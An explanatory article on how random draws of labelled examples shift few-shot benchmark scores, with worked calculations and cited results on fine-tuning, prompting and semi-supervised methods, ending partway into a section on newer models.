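# How the choice of labelled examples changes few-shot benchmark scores, and how to compare methods fairly

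## What a few-shot score measures

In few-shot learning, a machine learning system learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) puts the typical range at 0 to 50 examples per category. That is too few to train a neural network from scratch, so researchers usually start with a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images. To compare methods on a benchmark, they adapt each one to a small labelled set and score its accuracy on a much larger set of test items. They usually draw the small set at random from a bigger dataset, and a different draw can change the score, sometimes by tens of percentage points. A published score can therefore represent several different things, and a reader who confuses them may pick the wrong method.

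### One task, from pool to score

SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) turned it into a few-shot task in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. They drew 16 positive and 16 negative sentences at random from a pool of 6,920 labelled sentences. These 32 sentences are the example set (many papers say "support set"), and each random selection of this kind is a draw. A shot is one labelled example per class, so this is a 16-shot task. The method, meaning a pretrained model together with a recipe for adapting it, turns the 32 sentences into a classifier. The score is the percentage of 872 test sentences that the classifier labels correctly.

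If the pool holds roughly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, more than 10<sup>86</sup> different example sets of this size can be drawn from it. Gao and colleagues tried five of these sets and averaged the results.

### Four ways to use the example set

Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model on the example set, which updates its parameters. In the standard version, a researcher adds a new output layer with random starting values. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, the language model in the film-review experiments, that layer has 2,048 parameters, trained on only 32 sentences. Gao and colleagues also used a version with no new layer. They appended "It was ___." to each review and trained the model to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". In both versions, a single fine-tuned model labels all the test items.

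In-context learning puts labelled examples in the prompt, the text that a language model processes before it answers, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The unlabelled test item follows the examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used this approach with GPT-3, whose prompt had room for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks. Nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, so the examples can change each time. On most tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new set for every test item. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) does the same in its experiments on classifying table rows, on the grounds that a real user could not pick the best possible context for each task. A score from this procedure averages over many draws. Other set-ups use the same set for every test item. The evaluation tool lm-evaluation-harness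 lets the user choose between random sampling and taking the first *n* examples, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*.

Episodic evaluation replaces the single task with many small ones, called episodes. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) uses episodes to train a model under the conditions it will meet at test time, and they later became the standard test procedure in image recognition. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. Each episode draws a few classes at random from a large dataset, then draws some images from each class as labelled examples and others as test items. The method adapts to the examples, and its accuracy on the test items is recorded. The reported score is the average over many episodes, commonly 600. With five classes, five shots and 15 test images per class, an episode has 25 labelled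 examples and 75 test items. The classes, examples and test items all change together, so a low score in one episode may come from any of them. *Constrained Few-Shot Learning* (2022) makes a similar objection, that small test samples hide the effect of each example set, and instead scores every example set on all the test data.

Semi-supervised learning adds many unlabelled items to the labelled examples. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, gave their method, pattern-exploiting training, 32 labelled examples per task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. The method rewrites the task as fill-in-the-blank questions in several wordings and fine-tunes language models on the labelled examples for each wording. These models then estimate the probability of each possible label for every unlabelled item, and a final classifier trains on these "pseudo-labels". A poor set of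 labelled examples can therefore affect the final classifier through thousands of pseudo-labels. In *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025), by contrast, the pseudo-labels come from a separate pretrained model that never trained on the labelled set, so drawing a different labelled set doesn't change them.

### "32 examples" and "32-shot"

These two similar phrases can describe quite different amounts of data. Gao and colleagues count examples per class, so the total is *K* times the number of classes. Sixteen shots make 32 examples on film reviews but 96 on TREC, a dataset of questions in six categories. Brown and colleagues count all the examples in the prompt, so their *K* = 32 means 32 examples however many classes there are, whereas 32 shots per class on TREC would make 192. Schick and Schütze also use 32 in total. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues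 compared several language benchmarks in a table and needed a footnote to distinguish the two conventions. In their own benchmark, the number of shots varies from class to class, so a single *K* does not determine the total.

Even the total number of examples can understate how many labels an experiment uses. Gao and colleagues gave each run a second labelled set, as large as the example set, for choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a researcher fixes before training. Each of their film-review runs therefore used 64 labels. Drawing new examples for every test item takes far more. An experimenter who drew 32 new examples for each of 872 test sentences would use about 98 percent of a 6,920-sentence pool at least once. Each prompt would contain only 32 examples, but someone with only 32 labels could not repeat the procedure.

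### The score as a function of four inputs

Four things determine a few-shot score: the method *m*, the example set *E*, the training seed *r* and the test items *T*. For accuracy, the function is

$$s(m,E,r,T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{m,E,r}(x)=y\right]$$

Here *f* is the classifier that the method produces from *E* under seed *r*. The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gives item *x* its true label *y* and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of correct answers. The method includes all its settings and, for a language model, the wording of the prompt. A random seed is the number that starts a random generator. A training seed affects only choices such as the starting values of new parameters and the order of the training data, and does not change the example set. The notation is close to that of *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela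 and Cho, 2021), which treats a learning algorithm as a function of a training set and "random factors".

Most benchmarks hold *T* constant. To see what the example set does, a researcher also has to deal with *r*, because otherwise a lucky training run looks like a lucky draw. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models*, run each method that involves training randomness under three training seeds on each of 20 example sets, then average the three results to get one number per set. Written out, that number estimates

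$$s_m(E)=\mathbb{E}_r\left[s(m,E,r,T)\right]$$

which depends only on the method and the example set once the test items are settled.

### Three quantities behind one number

The single-set score is the value of *s<sub>m</sub>(E)* for one particular example set. Benchmark organisers measure it when they publish one set and have all entrants use it, as Schick and Schütze did when they drew 32 examples per task with a fixed seed. The comparison is fair because no method gets easier examples than another, but as Kang and colleagues point out about shared draws, the result is still conditional on which examples were drawn.

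The average score is the mean over all the example sets that the sampling procedure could produce:

$$\mu_m=\mathbb{E}_E\left[s_m(E)\right]$$

Someone who has to choose a method before any labels exist needs μ, because they cannot know which examples they will end up with. It corresponds to what Perez and colleagues call expected loss, with accuracy in place of loss. Nobody can run all 10<sup>86</sup> example sets, so a mean over five or 20 draws is only an estimate of μ. The standard deviation of *s<sub>m</sub>(E)* across example sets, written σ below, measures the spread between draws. A narrow confidence interval around the mean indicates that the researchers have estimated μ precisely, but σ can still be large.

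The lower-tail score describes how a method performs when the draw is unlucky. A hospital with 32 labelled scans and no prospect of more would most like to know the single-set score for those scans, but it has no other labelled scans to test on. The lower tail gives an idea of how bad that score could be. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, argue for the lower-tail score on the ground that most applications get one attempt and cannot average over hundreds.

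There is no single agreed measure of an unlucky draw. Fu and colleagues report the lowest accuracy among their episodes and also the mean of the ten lowest. Kang and colleagues report the mean over the worst 20 percent of draws, which for 20 draws means the four lowest scores. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{20}(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[s_m(E)\mid s_m(E)\le q_{20}(m)\right]$$

where *q*<sub>20</sub> is the score that a fifth of all draws fail to exceed. The abbreviation stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance. The plain minimum has an awkward property: it can only stay level or fall as a researcher adds draws, so a minimum over 500 episodes is not comparable with a minimum over 20. The other measures differ in severity too. If scores follow a bell curve, CVaR<sub>20</sub> lies about 1.4σ below the average, while the mean of the ten worst in 500 lies about 2.4σ below. Fu and colleagues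 also use μ − 3σ as a stand-in for the worst case, and under a bell curve only about one draw in 740 comes out lower than that.

The three quantities can rank methods differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a two-class task has only four possible example sets, all equally likely, and two methods get the following percentages correct.

| Example set | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---:|---:|
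| 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 88 | 78 |
| 3 | 59 | 77 |
| 4 | 91 | 81 |
| **Average** | **82** | **79** |
| **Worst case** | **59** | **77** |

A benchmark that published set 1 would put P ahead by 10 points, and one that published set 3 would put Q ahead by 18. Both results would be correct for their set. A company that expects to build hundreds of such classifiers, each from new labels, does better with P, because P averages three more correct answers per hundred even with its occasional failures included. The hospital, which has only 32 scans, has reason to prefer Q, whose score never drops below 77.

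Drawing only once does not by itself make Q the better choice. If every correct answer is worth the same, P still gives the higher expected number of correct answers, even for a single draw. Q becomes the better choice when a bad classifier does more harm than its number of wrong answers suggests. This is often the case. On a balanced two-class task, guessing gets 50 percent, so a classifier at 59 percent may be of no use.

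## How the example set changes what a trained model learns

A trained classifier separates its classes with a boundary. When there are few labelled examples, the position of that boundary depends heavily on which ones the researcher happened to draw. In a small enough case, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose every item is a single number and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Items in the lower class follow a bell curve centred on −1, and items in the upper class follow one centred on +1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The method averages the labelled examples of each class and gives a new item the label of the closer average, so the boundary lies midway between the two averages.

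The ideal boundary is at 0. The classes overlap even there, so the classifier gets 84 percent of items right, and no other boundary does better. If the boundary lands at some other point *t*, accuracy is

$$A(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(1-t)+\Phi(1+t)\right]$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Random draws scatter the boundary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(2*K*), where *K* is the number of examples per class. With one example per class that is 0.71. Accuracy is 79 percent when the boundary is one such deviation off and 67 percent when it is two off.

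The method also attaches each label to the wrong side if the lower-class example is a larger number than the upper-class one. Accuracy then drops to 1 − *A*(*t*), which is always below half. With one example per class, about 8 percent of draws reverse the labels this way.

| Examples per class | Standard deviation of the boundary | Accuracy, one deviation off | Accuracy, two deviations off | Draws with classes reversed |
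|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.71 | 79% | 67% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 81% | 74% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 83% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 84% | 83% | under 1 in 100 million |

Over all possible draws, average accuracy rises from 75 percent with one example per class to 84 percent with 16, and the draw-to-draw spread σ falls from 17 points to about half a point. The spread in the boundary's position falls much less, to a quarter of its original value. Accuracy becomes so much steadier partly because reversals, which cause most of the 17-point spread, almost never happen with 16 examples per class. Accuracy is also nearly flat around the ideal boundary, so small errors in the boundary's position barely reduce it.

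Zeng and Zubiaga (2022), in *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification*, built one such classifier, SEED, which decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. A pretrained language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SEED takes the difference between the claim's embedding and the evidence's, averages these differences within each class, and gives a new pair the label of the nearest average. With ordinary pretrained models, most of the gain in accuracy came early, as in the calculation. Accuracy rose from under 40 percent with two examples per class to around 55 percent with ten, and peaked near 60 percent with 30.

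An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, many of which may have nothing to do with the task, so 16 examples per class may be too few even if they seem like plenty with a single feature. Suppose each item in the two-class case also had 99 useless features, each pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible accuracy would still be 84 percent, but average accuracy would drop to about 55 percent with one example per class and reach only about 69 percent with 16. The two class averages differ a little by chance on every useless feature, and the method has no way to separate these chance differences from the one real difference.

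Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, proved a related result for two bell-shaped clusters in *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of features (2,560 in their own image network). If the distance between the clusters grows in proportion to *d*, almost any pair of examples produces an accurate boundary. They conclude that few-shot learning needs wider gaps between classes than ordinary supervised learning does. But they proved only that such a gap is enough, and a smaller one may also work.

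### Outliers, missing subtypes and wrong labels

On the line, an example is typical of its class if it lies near the class average. If the only upper-class example is at +3, two standard deviations above the class average, the boundary moves from 0 to +1 and accuracy falls by ten points. If that outlier is one of 16 upper-class examples, the boundary moves by only 0.06. Having typical examples therefore matters most when there are very few examples.

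The examples in a real class rarely form one neat cluster. *Fair Comparison* (Gwilliam, Teuscher et al., 2021) illustrates this with photographs of blue jays in six poses so different that a layperson might not recognise them as one species. Even a careful choice of five training images cannot show all six poses. If the poses were equally common, 16 random images would miss at least one about 30 percent of the time.

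A missing subtype can lower accuracy more when it is common. A subtype that makes up a quarter of its class is absent from 16 random examples of that class only 1 percent of the time, but a classifier trained without it may fail on a quarter of the class's test items. A subtype that makes up 5 percent is absent 44 percent of the time, but it affects few test items. With one example per class, all but one of each class's subtypes are missing.

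Wrong labels have a similar effect. If one of the 16 upper-class examples is really a lower-class item, the average shifts from +1 to about 0.88, and the boundary hardly moves. With one example per class, the same mistake means that both examples come from the lower class. Either one is equally likely to be larger, so average accuracy is exactly 50 percent. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that StanfordCars, part of a widely used few-shot benchmark, has many mislabelled images and outliers.

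### Testing typicality with one label per class

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) tested typicality directly in *FixMatch*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. FixMatch is a semi-supervised method that gives the network a slightly shifted or flipped copy of an unlabelled image. If the network assigns at least 95 percent probability to one class, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. The network then trains to predict the pseudo-label from a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

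Sohn and colleagues drew four random example sets with one image per class and trained four times on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.58 to 85.32 percent, with a median of 64.28. Runs that shared a set were much closer together. All four on the first set scored between 61 and 67 percent, and all four on the second scored between 68 and 75. So the choice of ten images caused most of the variation, and training randomness caused less.

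A second experiment used an existing ranking of the training images from most to least representative of their class, and drew one example set from each of eight bands of that ranking. The most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78 percent and a best run of 84 percent. Images from the middle of the ranking gave 65 percent, close to the median for random sets. The least typical images gave 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

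The experiment used only one set per band, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring bands. However, the 68-point gap between the two end bands is much larger than the variation from repeated training on one set, which was only about seven points. The ranking doesn't help someone who has few labels, because it came from many models trained on the full labelled dataset.

The spread in accuracy narrowed quickly with more labels. Across five draws, the standard deviation was 3.35 points with four labels per class, 0.33 with 25 and 0.15 with 400. The 3.35-point figure overstates the effect of the draw because accuracy also depends on the random seed. When Sohn and colleagues trained on a single set of four labels per class under five random seeds, accuracy still varied from 86.7 to 94.5 percent.

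Smith and Conovaloff (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives on One-Shot Semi-supervised Learning*, repeated the one-label experiment with six sets of images, with four runs for each. The average accuracies were 63, 71, 65, 64, 45 and 58 percent. (These are two to ten points higher than the mean of the class accuracies printed beside them, so they are best taken as approximate.) They also found that the network tended to learn each class either almost perfectly or hardly at all. With three of the six sets it recognised at least 96 percent of the deer, and with two others practically none.

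Pseudo-labelling is a likely explanation. If the network at first confidently mistakes most deer for horses, those mistakes become training data, and further training reinforces them. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying all of one class lowers accuracy by ten points. The labelled images do not always determine which of two similar classes the network learns to recognise. With the same labelled set, the network recognised 94.3 percent of dogs and no cats in one run, and 93.2 percent of cats and no dogs in another. Both runs scored about 65 percent averaged over the ten classes.

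Smith and Conovaloff therefore advise people to look through their unlabelled images and pick an iconic one for each class. They had not yet tested this advice, and it assumes that a person can tell by looking which images will train a network well.

### Searching for the worst example set

Agarwal and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. They studied six meta-learning algorithms, which train on many small tasks to adapt quickly to new ones, and searched for the example sets that made them perform worst. Each test task had five classes, with 400 candidate images and 200 test images per class. They started from a random set, tried every candidate for the first class, kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy, and moved on to the next class. They stopped after three passes through the classes.

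In one task, the classes were snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone, and one of the first example sets the search tried scored 73.5 percent. Choosing the worst snail example lowered accuracy to 53.8 percent, and also choosing the worst red pepper example lowered it to 37 percent. By the end of the first pass, accuracy was 2.9 percent.

The results were similar across tasks. On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark made from small photographs, these were the average results for MetaOptNet-SVM, one of the stronger algorithms:

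| Examples per class | Worst set found | Random sets | Best set found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.3% | 70.8% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |

Guessing would score 20 percent, so training on the worst single examples gave lower accuracy than having no examples. A classifier scores below chance only when it systematically confuses classes, much as it does after a reversed draw on the line.

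In the examples that Agarwal and colleagues printed, the labels were correct and most images seemed representative. They singled out only two images in the bad set as potentially problematic: a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a greyscale picture of a plain. The network's features do not easily explain the low scores either. On one test task, the worst set scored 2.9 percent, but a linear classifier using the same features reached 94.3 percent when trained on all 400 candidates per class.

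The search proves that such sets exist, but it does not measure how often a random draw would produce one. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets it evaluated scored below 50 percent, a proportion that reflects a search designed to find failures.

The two-class calculation shows that a very harmful example set can exist but almost never be drawn at random. Suppose someone with 400 candidates per class picks the ten highest from the lower class and the ten lowest from the upper class. The lower class's examples then average about +1.3 and the upper class's about −1.3, so the classes swap places and accuracy falls to about 16 percent. A random draw of ten per class reverses them only about once in 260,000 draws. The figures for random sets are therefore more informative for an average user. The worst-case figures matter more where someone might choose the examples maliciously, or where a single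 failure would be very serious.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by training on the worst examples the search found. For MetaOptNet-SVM with one example per class, the worst accuracy on training tasks rose from 9.7 to 93.5 percent. On test tasks, which contain new classes, it went from 5.3 to 5.0 percent. The training had pulled the familiar classes further apart, but not the new ones.

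### Three example sets, two winners

Language models trained on a few dozen examples are also sensitive to which examples are chosen, and Schick and Schütze found that the choice could change the outcome of a comparison. They compared pattern-exploiting training (PET) with GPT-3 on three tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In CB and RTE, a model judges whether a text implies a statement, and in MultiRC it judges candidate answers to questions about a passage.

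Schick and Schütze drew three sets of 32 examples per task and released the first as FewGLUE. They skipped PET's final training step on unlabelled data to isolate the effect of the labelled examples. The GPT-3 column contains the scores that Brown and colleagues published.

| Measure | PET, first set | PET, second set | PET, third set | GPT-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CB accuracy | 83.9 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 82.1 |
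| CB F1 | 76.2 | 57.4 | 84.0 | 57.2 |
| RTE accuracy | 66.4 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 72.9 |
| MultiRC exact match | 38.9 | 39.2 | 34.7 | 32.5 |
| MultiRC F1 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 76.3 | 74.8 |
| **Average** | **68.0** | **63.2** | **67.6** | **65.4** |

PET scores higher with the first and third sets but lower with the second, so a paper that used only the second set would have reported that PET was worse.

The ranking of GPT-3 and PET is more consistent on individual tasks than on the average. GPT-3 scores higher on RTE with every set, and PET scores higher on MultiRC with every set. On CB, PET is either ahead or nearly level. The overall order changes because PET's large lead on CB disappears with the second set. That lead depends mostly on CB's F1 score, which ranges from 57.4 to 84.0, while accuracy ranges only from 82.1 to 87.5.

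Even in accuracy, the best and worst PET runs on CB differ by only three items in the development set, on which both methods were scored. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists 57 items in this set, but the dataset pages of TensorFlow and Hugging Face, which distribute the data, list 56. The reported scores are possible only with 56 items, since 46, 47 and 49 correct answers out of 56 give 82.1, 83.9 and 87.5 percent, and no whole number out of 57 gives any of these.

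F1 can swing so widely because rare classes can count as much as common ones. The F1 score for one class combines how often the model is right when it predicts that class with how many of the class's items it finds. CB has three classes, and few of its items are "neutral", meaning that the text neither implies nor contradicts the statement. Wang and colleagues chose the unweighted mean of the three class scores, so the few neutral items count for a third of the total. A model that gets every neutral item wrong cannot score above 66.7, even if it gets every other item right. PET's 57.4 and GPT-3's 57.2 are what one would expect from such models.

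If accuracy were the only measure for CB, PET would average 69.3, 67.4 and 68.1 on the three sets, while GPT-3 would average 69.6 and rank first every time. Schick and Schütze's experiment shows that the draw of examples can reverse a published ranking, but here the reversal came from a few items that the scoring rule weights heavily.

### How the spread varies with method and shot count

Scores still vary with the choice of examples when the pretrained model is stronger. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a pretrained image model, on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. With one image per class, the 95 percent interval for the score on a single task ran from under 50 percent to over 80 percent. If those scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation, σ, is about eight points. Luo and colleagues call this a "sampling lottery" and warn that changing the seed can change which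 method ranks first.

Kang and colleagues found an even wider range on chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset with four classes. They used CoOp, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and learns only a numerical prompt for its text encoder. Over 20 draws, after averaging out training randomness, CoOp's accuracy ranged from 33.9 to 74.4 percent. Two newer methods in the same family, vMFCoOp and BiomedCoOp, had narrower ranges of 30.5 and 17.3 points on the same draws. BiomedCLIP, the pretrained model that all three use, scores 66.5 percent on this dataset with no labelled examples, which is 32.6 points above CoOp's accuracy on its worst draw.

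Kang and colleagues measured the spread for 13 methods, all built on BiomedCLIP, across 11 medical datasets. The table gives mean accuracy and draw-to-draw spread for seven of them, averaged over the datasets. BiomedCLIP alone scores 54.35 percent and has no spread because it uses no examples.

| Method | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tip-Adapter | 55.12 ± 0.60 | 55.99 ± 0.81 | 57.16 ± 1.10 | 59.22 ± 1.45 | 61.91 ± 1.42 |
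| CLIP-LoRA | 54.82 ± 1.18 | 54.82 ± 1.09 | 55.23 ± 0.91 | 56.15 ± 1.15 | 59.71 ± 1.40 |
| TAMP | 54.53 ± 0.72 | 56.47 ± 6.70 | 62.66 ± 5.03 | 67.91 ± 3.32 | 72.11 ± 2.25 |
| PARA | 58.70 ± 3.30 | 62.11 ± 3.49 | 66.10 ± 3.78 | 71.80 ± 2.64 | 76.03 ± 2.09 |
| BiomedCoOp | 56.89 ± 5.12 | 60.93 ± 3.82 | 65.16 ± 3.32 | 69.01 ± 2.18 | 71.86 ± 1.61 |
| CoOp | 50.12 ± 6.95 | 54.75 ± 5.03 | 57.74 ± 4.13 | 61.82 ± 2.91 | 66.67 ± 2.50 |
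| CLAP | 47.74 ± 9.41 | 55.69 ± 6.66 | 61.20 ± 4.89 | 66.72 ± 3.22 | 70.53 ± 2.40 |

CLAP matches the two-class calculation most closely. Its spread falls almost exactly in proportion to 1/√*K*, the rate at which the boundary converges to the line. With one shot, it is 6.6 points worse on average than the untouched pretrained model.

Tip-Adapter shows the opposite pattern, with its spread growing from 0.60 to 1.42 points as the number of examples increases. With one shot, its mean is within a point of BiomedCLIP's own score, so the examples have hardly changed the predictions and a different draw can make little difference. TAMP seems to switch from this pattern to the other. Its score stays close to the pretrained score with one shot, but its spread jumps from 0.72 to 6.70 points with two.

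### Why pretrained knowledge steadies a method

A prediction that comes from pretraining is the same for every draw of examples, so the more weight a method gives it, the less the choice of examples can affect the result. On the line, suppose a pretrained model supplies a fixed boundary and correctly identifies which class is on which side. The method then moves the boundary only a quarter of the way towards the one the examples suggest. With one example per class, the boundary's standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.18, the same as for 16 examples per class without the pretrained model. If the fixed boundary is near 0, nearly every draw gives about 84 percent accuracy.

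Kang and colleagues' own method, PARA, works on this principle. It starts from the frozen model's prediction and moves part of the way towards a prediction learned from the examples. The step size depends on how consistent the examples are with one another and how much they differ from the text description of their class. When Kang and colleagues used the learned prediction alone, the average spread rose from 3.06 to 4.84 points, and mean accuracy fell from 66.95 to 64.98 percent. This is better evidence than a comparison between different methods, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

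The spread in scores depends on how far the labelled examples can still move the final prediction, not just on whether the method uses pretrained knowledge. CLAP starts from a classifier based on the text descriptions and penalises departures from it, yet it has the largest one-shot spread in the table.

According to GPT-3's developers, the exact choice of examples made little difference to its scores. Schick and Schütze suggest a similar reason for this. They suspect that GPT-3 gains much less from labelled examples than PET does, which would mean that a poor set does less harm to its scores.

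A method with that kind of stability can be much less accurate. Suppose the pretrained boundary on the line is at +2 instead of 0. A method that moves it only a quarter of the way towards the examples puts it near +1.5 and scores about 65 percent. With one example per class, its spread is only three points, against 17 for a method that relies on the examples alone. But with 16 examples per class it still scores 65 percent, while the other method reaches 84.

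PARA has this problem on CHMNIST, a set of tissue images in eight classes. The frozen model classifies only 30.4 percent of the images correctly. The part of PARA that learns from the examples averages 75.3 percent by itself, and mixing in the frozen model's prediction lowers the average to 67.0. The loss shrinks from 12.4 points with one shot to 2.9 with 16.

Tip-Adapter's small spread also looks less attractive because its accuracy is lower than CLAP's. With 16 shots, Tip-Adapter averages 61.9 percent over all its draws, while CLAP averages 66.8 percent over the lowest-scoring fifth of its draws.

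## How examples in a prompt change a language model's score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far, which includes any labelled examples in the prompt. To classify a film review, an experimenter compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" after the review and takes the more likely word as the answer. The examples affect both probabilities, so changing them can change the model's answers, and therefore its score, even though the model stays the same.

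### What the examples contribute

One way examples change a score is by showing the model what form the answer should take. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. A bare passage doesn't indicate that the sentence should end with the next word, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues put solved fill-in-the-blank examples before each passage, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. A single example was not enough to establish the pattern, and accuracy with one was 72.5 percent.

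Examples also indicate which words serve as labels, which matters because models favour some words from the start. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 equally common categories. GPT-3 generally overused category names that are common on the web.

It is less clear how much examples teach the task itself. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argues that they mainly identify a task the model can already do. A few translated sentences cannot contain the vocabulary and grammar of two languages, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned both languages in pretraining. This explanation works less well for invented tasks. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a punctuation mark or space inserted between letters, such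 as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 recovered the original word 8 percent of the time with no examples, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with 100. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain many such strings, so GPT-3 probably learned the rule from the prompt.

Using wrong labels is a more direct test. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, paired each text in a pool with every possible label and drew examples from the result. On AG News, which has four news topics, three-quarters of these pairs were wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, still averaged 75.1 percent. Correctly labelled examples raised the average by about eight points, to 83.5 percent. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they raised it by only 0.2 points.

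### How four examples can tilt the answers

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. They found that the model overpredicted whichever label was more common in the prompt and whichever came last. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the last label had the stronger effect, and the model labelled nearly 90 percent of the test reviews negative. The model also strongly favoured "Negative" after two positive examples followed by two negative ones, even though the prompt had equal numbers of each.

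A tilt this large limits accuracy, however well the model can tell positive reviews from negative ones. If half the reviews are positive and the model labels only 10 percent positive, it mislabels at least 40 percent of all the reviews, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60 percent. Likewise, on the two-class line in the previous section, a boundary that puts 90 percent of items in one class gets only about 60 percent right.

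Random sampling often produces unbalanced prompts. When four examples are drawn from a balanced pool with two labels, the prompt has two of each label only 37.5 percent of the time. Half of all draws split three to one, and one in eight contains only one label.

A model that favours one label may still rank the reviews well. With one prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the model gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, including many negative ones. Raising the cut-off for answering "Positive" from 50 to 68 percent would have given an accuracy of 94 percent. To estimate the bias without extra labels, they replaced the test review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, in that order, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent chance of being positive. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". With two labels,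 this is equivalent to raising the cut-off from 50 to 61.8 percent.

Label tilt explains much of the spread across prompts in some models, but by no means all of it in others. If it were the main cause, calibration would remove most of the spread. That was roughly true for OPT-13B, another open model, in Chang and Jia's tests on film reviews. Calibration cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.0 to 6.8 points and raised average accuracy from 68.5 to 84.7 percent. For GPT-J, the standard deviation fell only from 11.2 to 9.5 points, and average accuracy dropped by 2.3 points.

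### The first measurements

The early experiments tested models that are now several generations old. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four film reviews and tried each set in all 24 possible orders on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. They also varied the number of examples on three datasets, and the spread in accuracy was still high with 16 examples. Larger models did not always reduce the spread.

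In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of example order on 11 classification tasks, mostly with four examples per prompt. For most models, they used five sets of examples and tried each set in 24 orders. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 78.0 percent accuracy on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. With the same prompt, one version of GPT-2 scored 88.7 percent and a smaller version scored 51.6 percent. Most of the prompts that failed produced heavily unbalanced predictions, which is consistent with the label-tilt account.

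Chang and Jia sampled 50 prompts for each task and scored every prompt on 1,000 test items. Each prompt had three or four examples, with every class represented.

| Task | GPT-J, mean ± s.d. | GPT-J, worst prompt | OPT-13B, mean ± s.d. | OPT-13B, worst prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 77.8 ± 11.2 | 50.8 | 68.5 ± 14.0 | 50.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.0 ± 3.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 ± 5.6 | 49.7 |
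| Subj (subjective or objective) | 59.8 ± 8.3 | 50.1 | 60.9 ± 10.2 | 49.8 |
| SciCite (purpose of a citation) | 43.8 ± 7.2 | 33.6 | 42.8 ± 3.6 | 35.0 |
| AG News (news topics) | 83.5 ± 3.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 ± 5.9 | 64.2 |

On the four tasks other than AG News, the worst prompt did about as well as guessing. These figures reflect both which examples were drawn and the order they appeared in. The next section separates the two effects.

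### Whether the choice still matters in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of measurement on 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. They drew ten example sets per task, put each in ten orders and scored every prompt on 500 test items. Classification prompts had two examples per class, and prompts for mathematics problems had eight examples in total. The standard deviation of scores between example sets averaged 2.3 points across all models and tasks.

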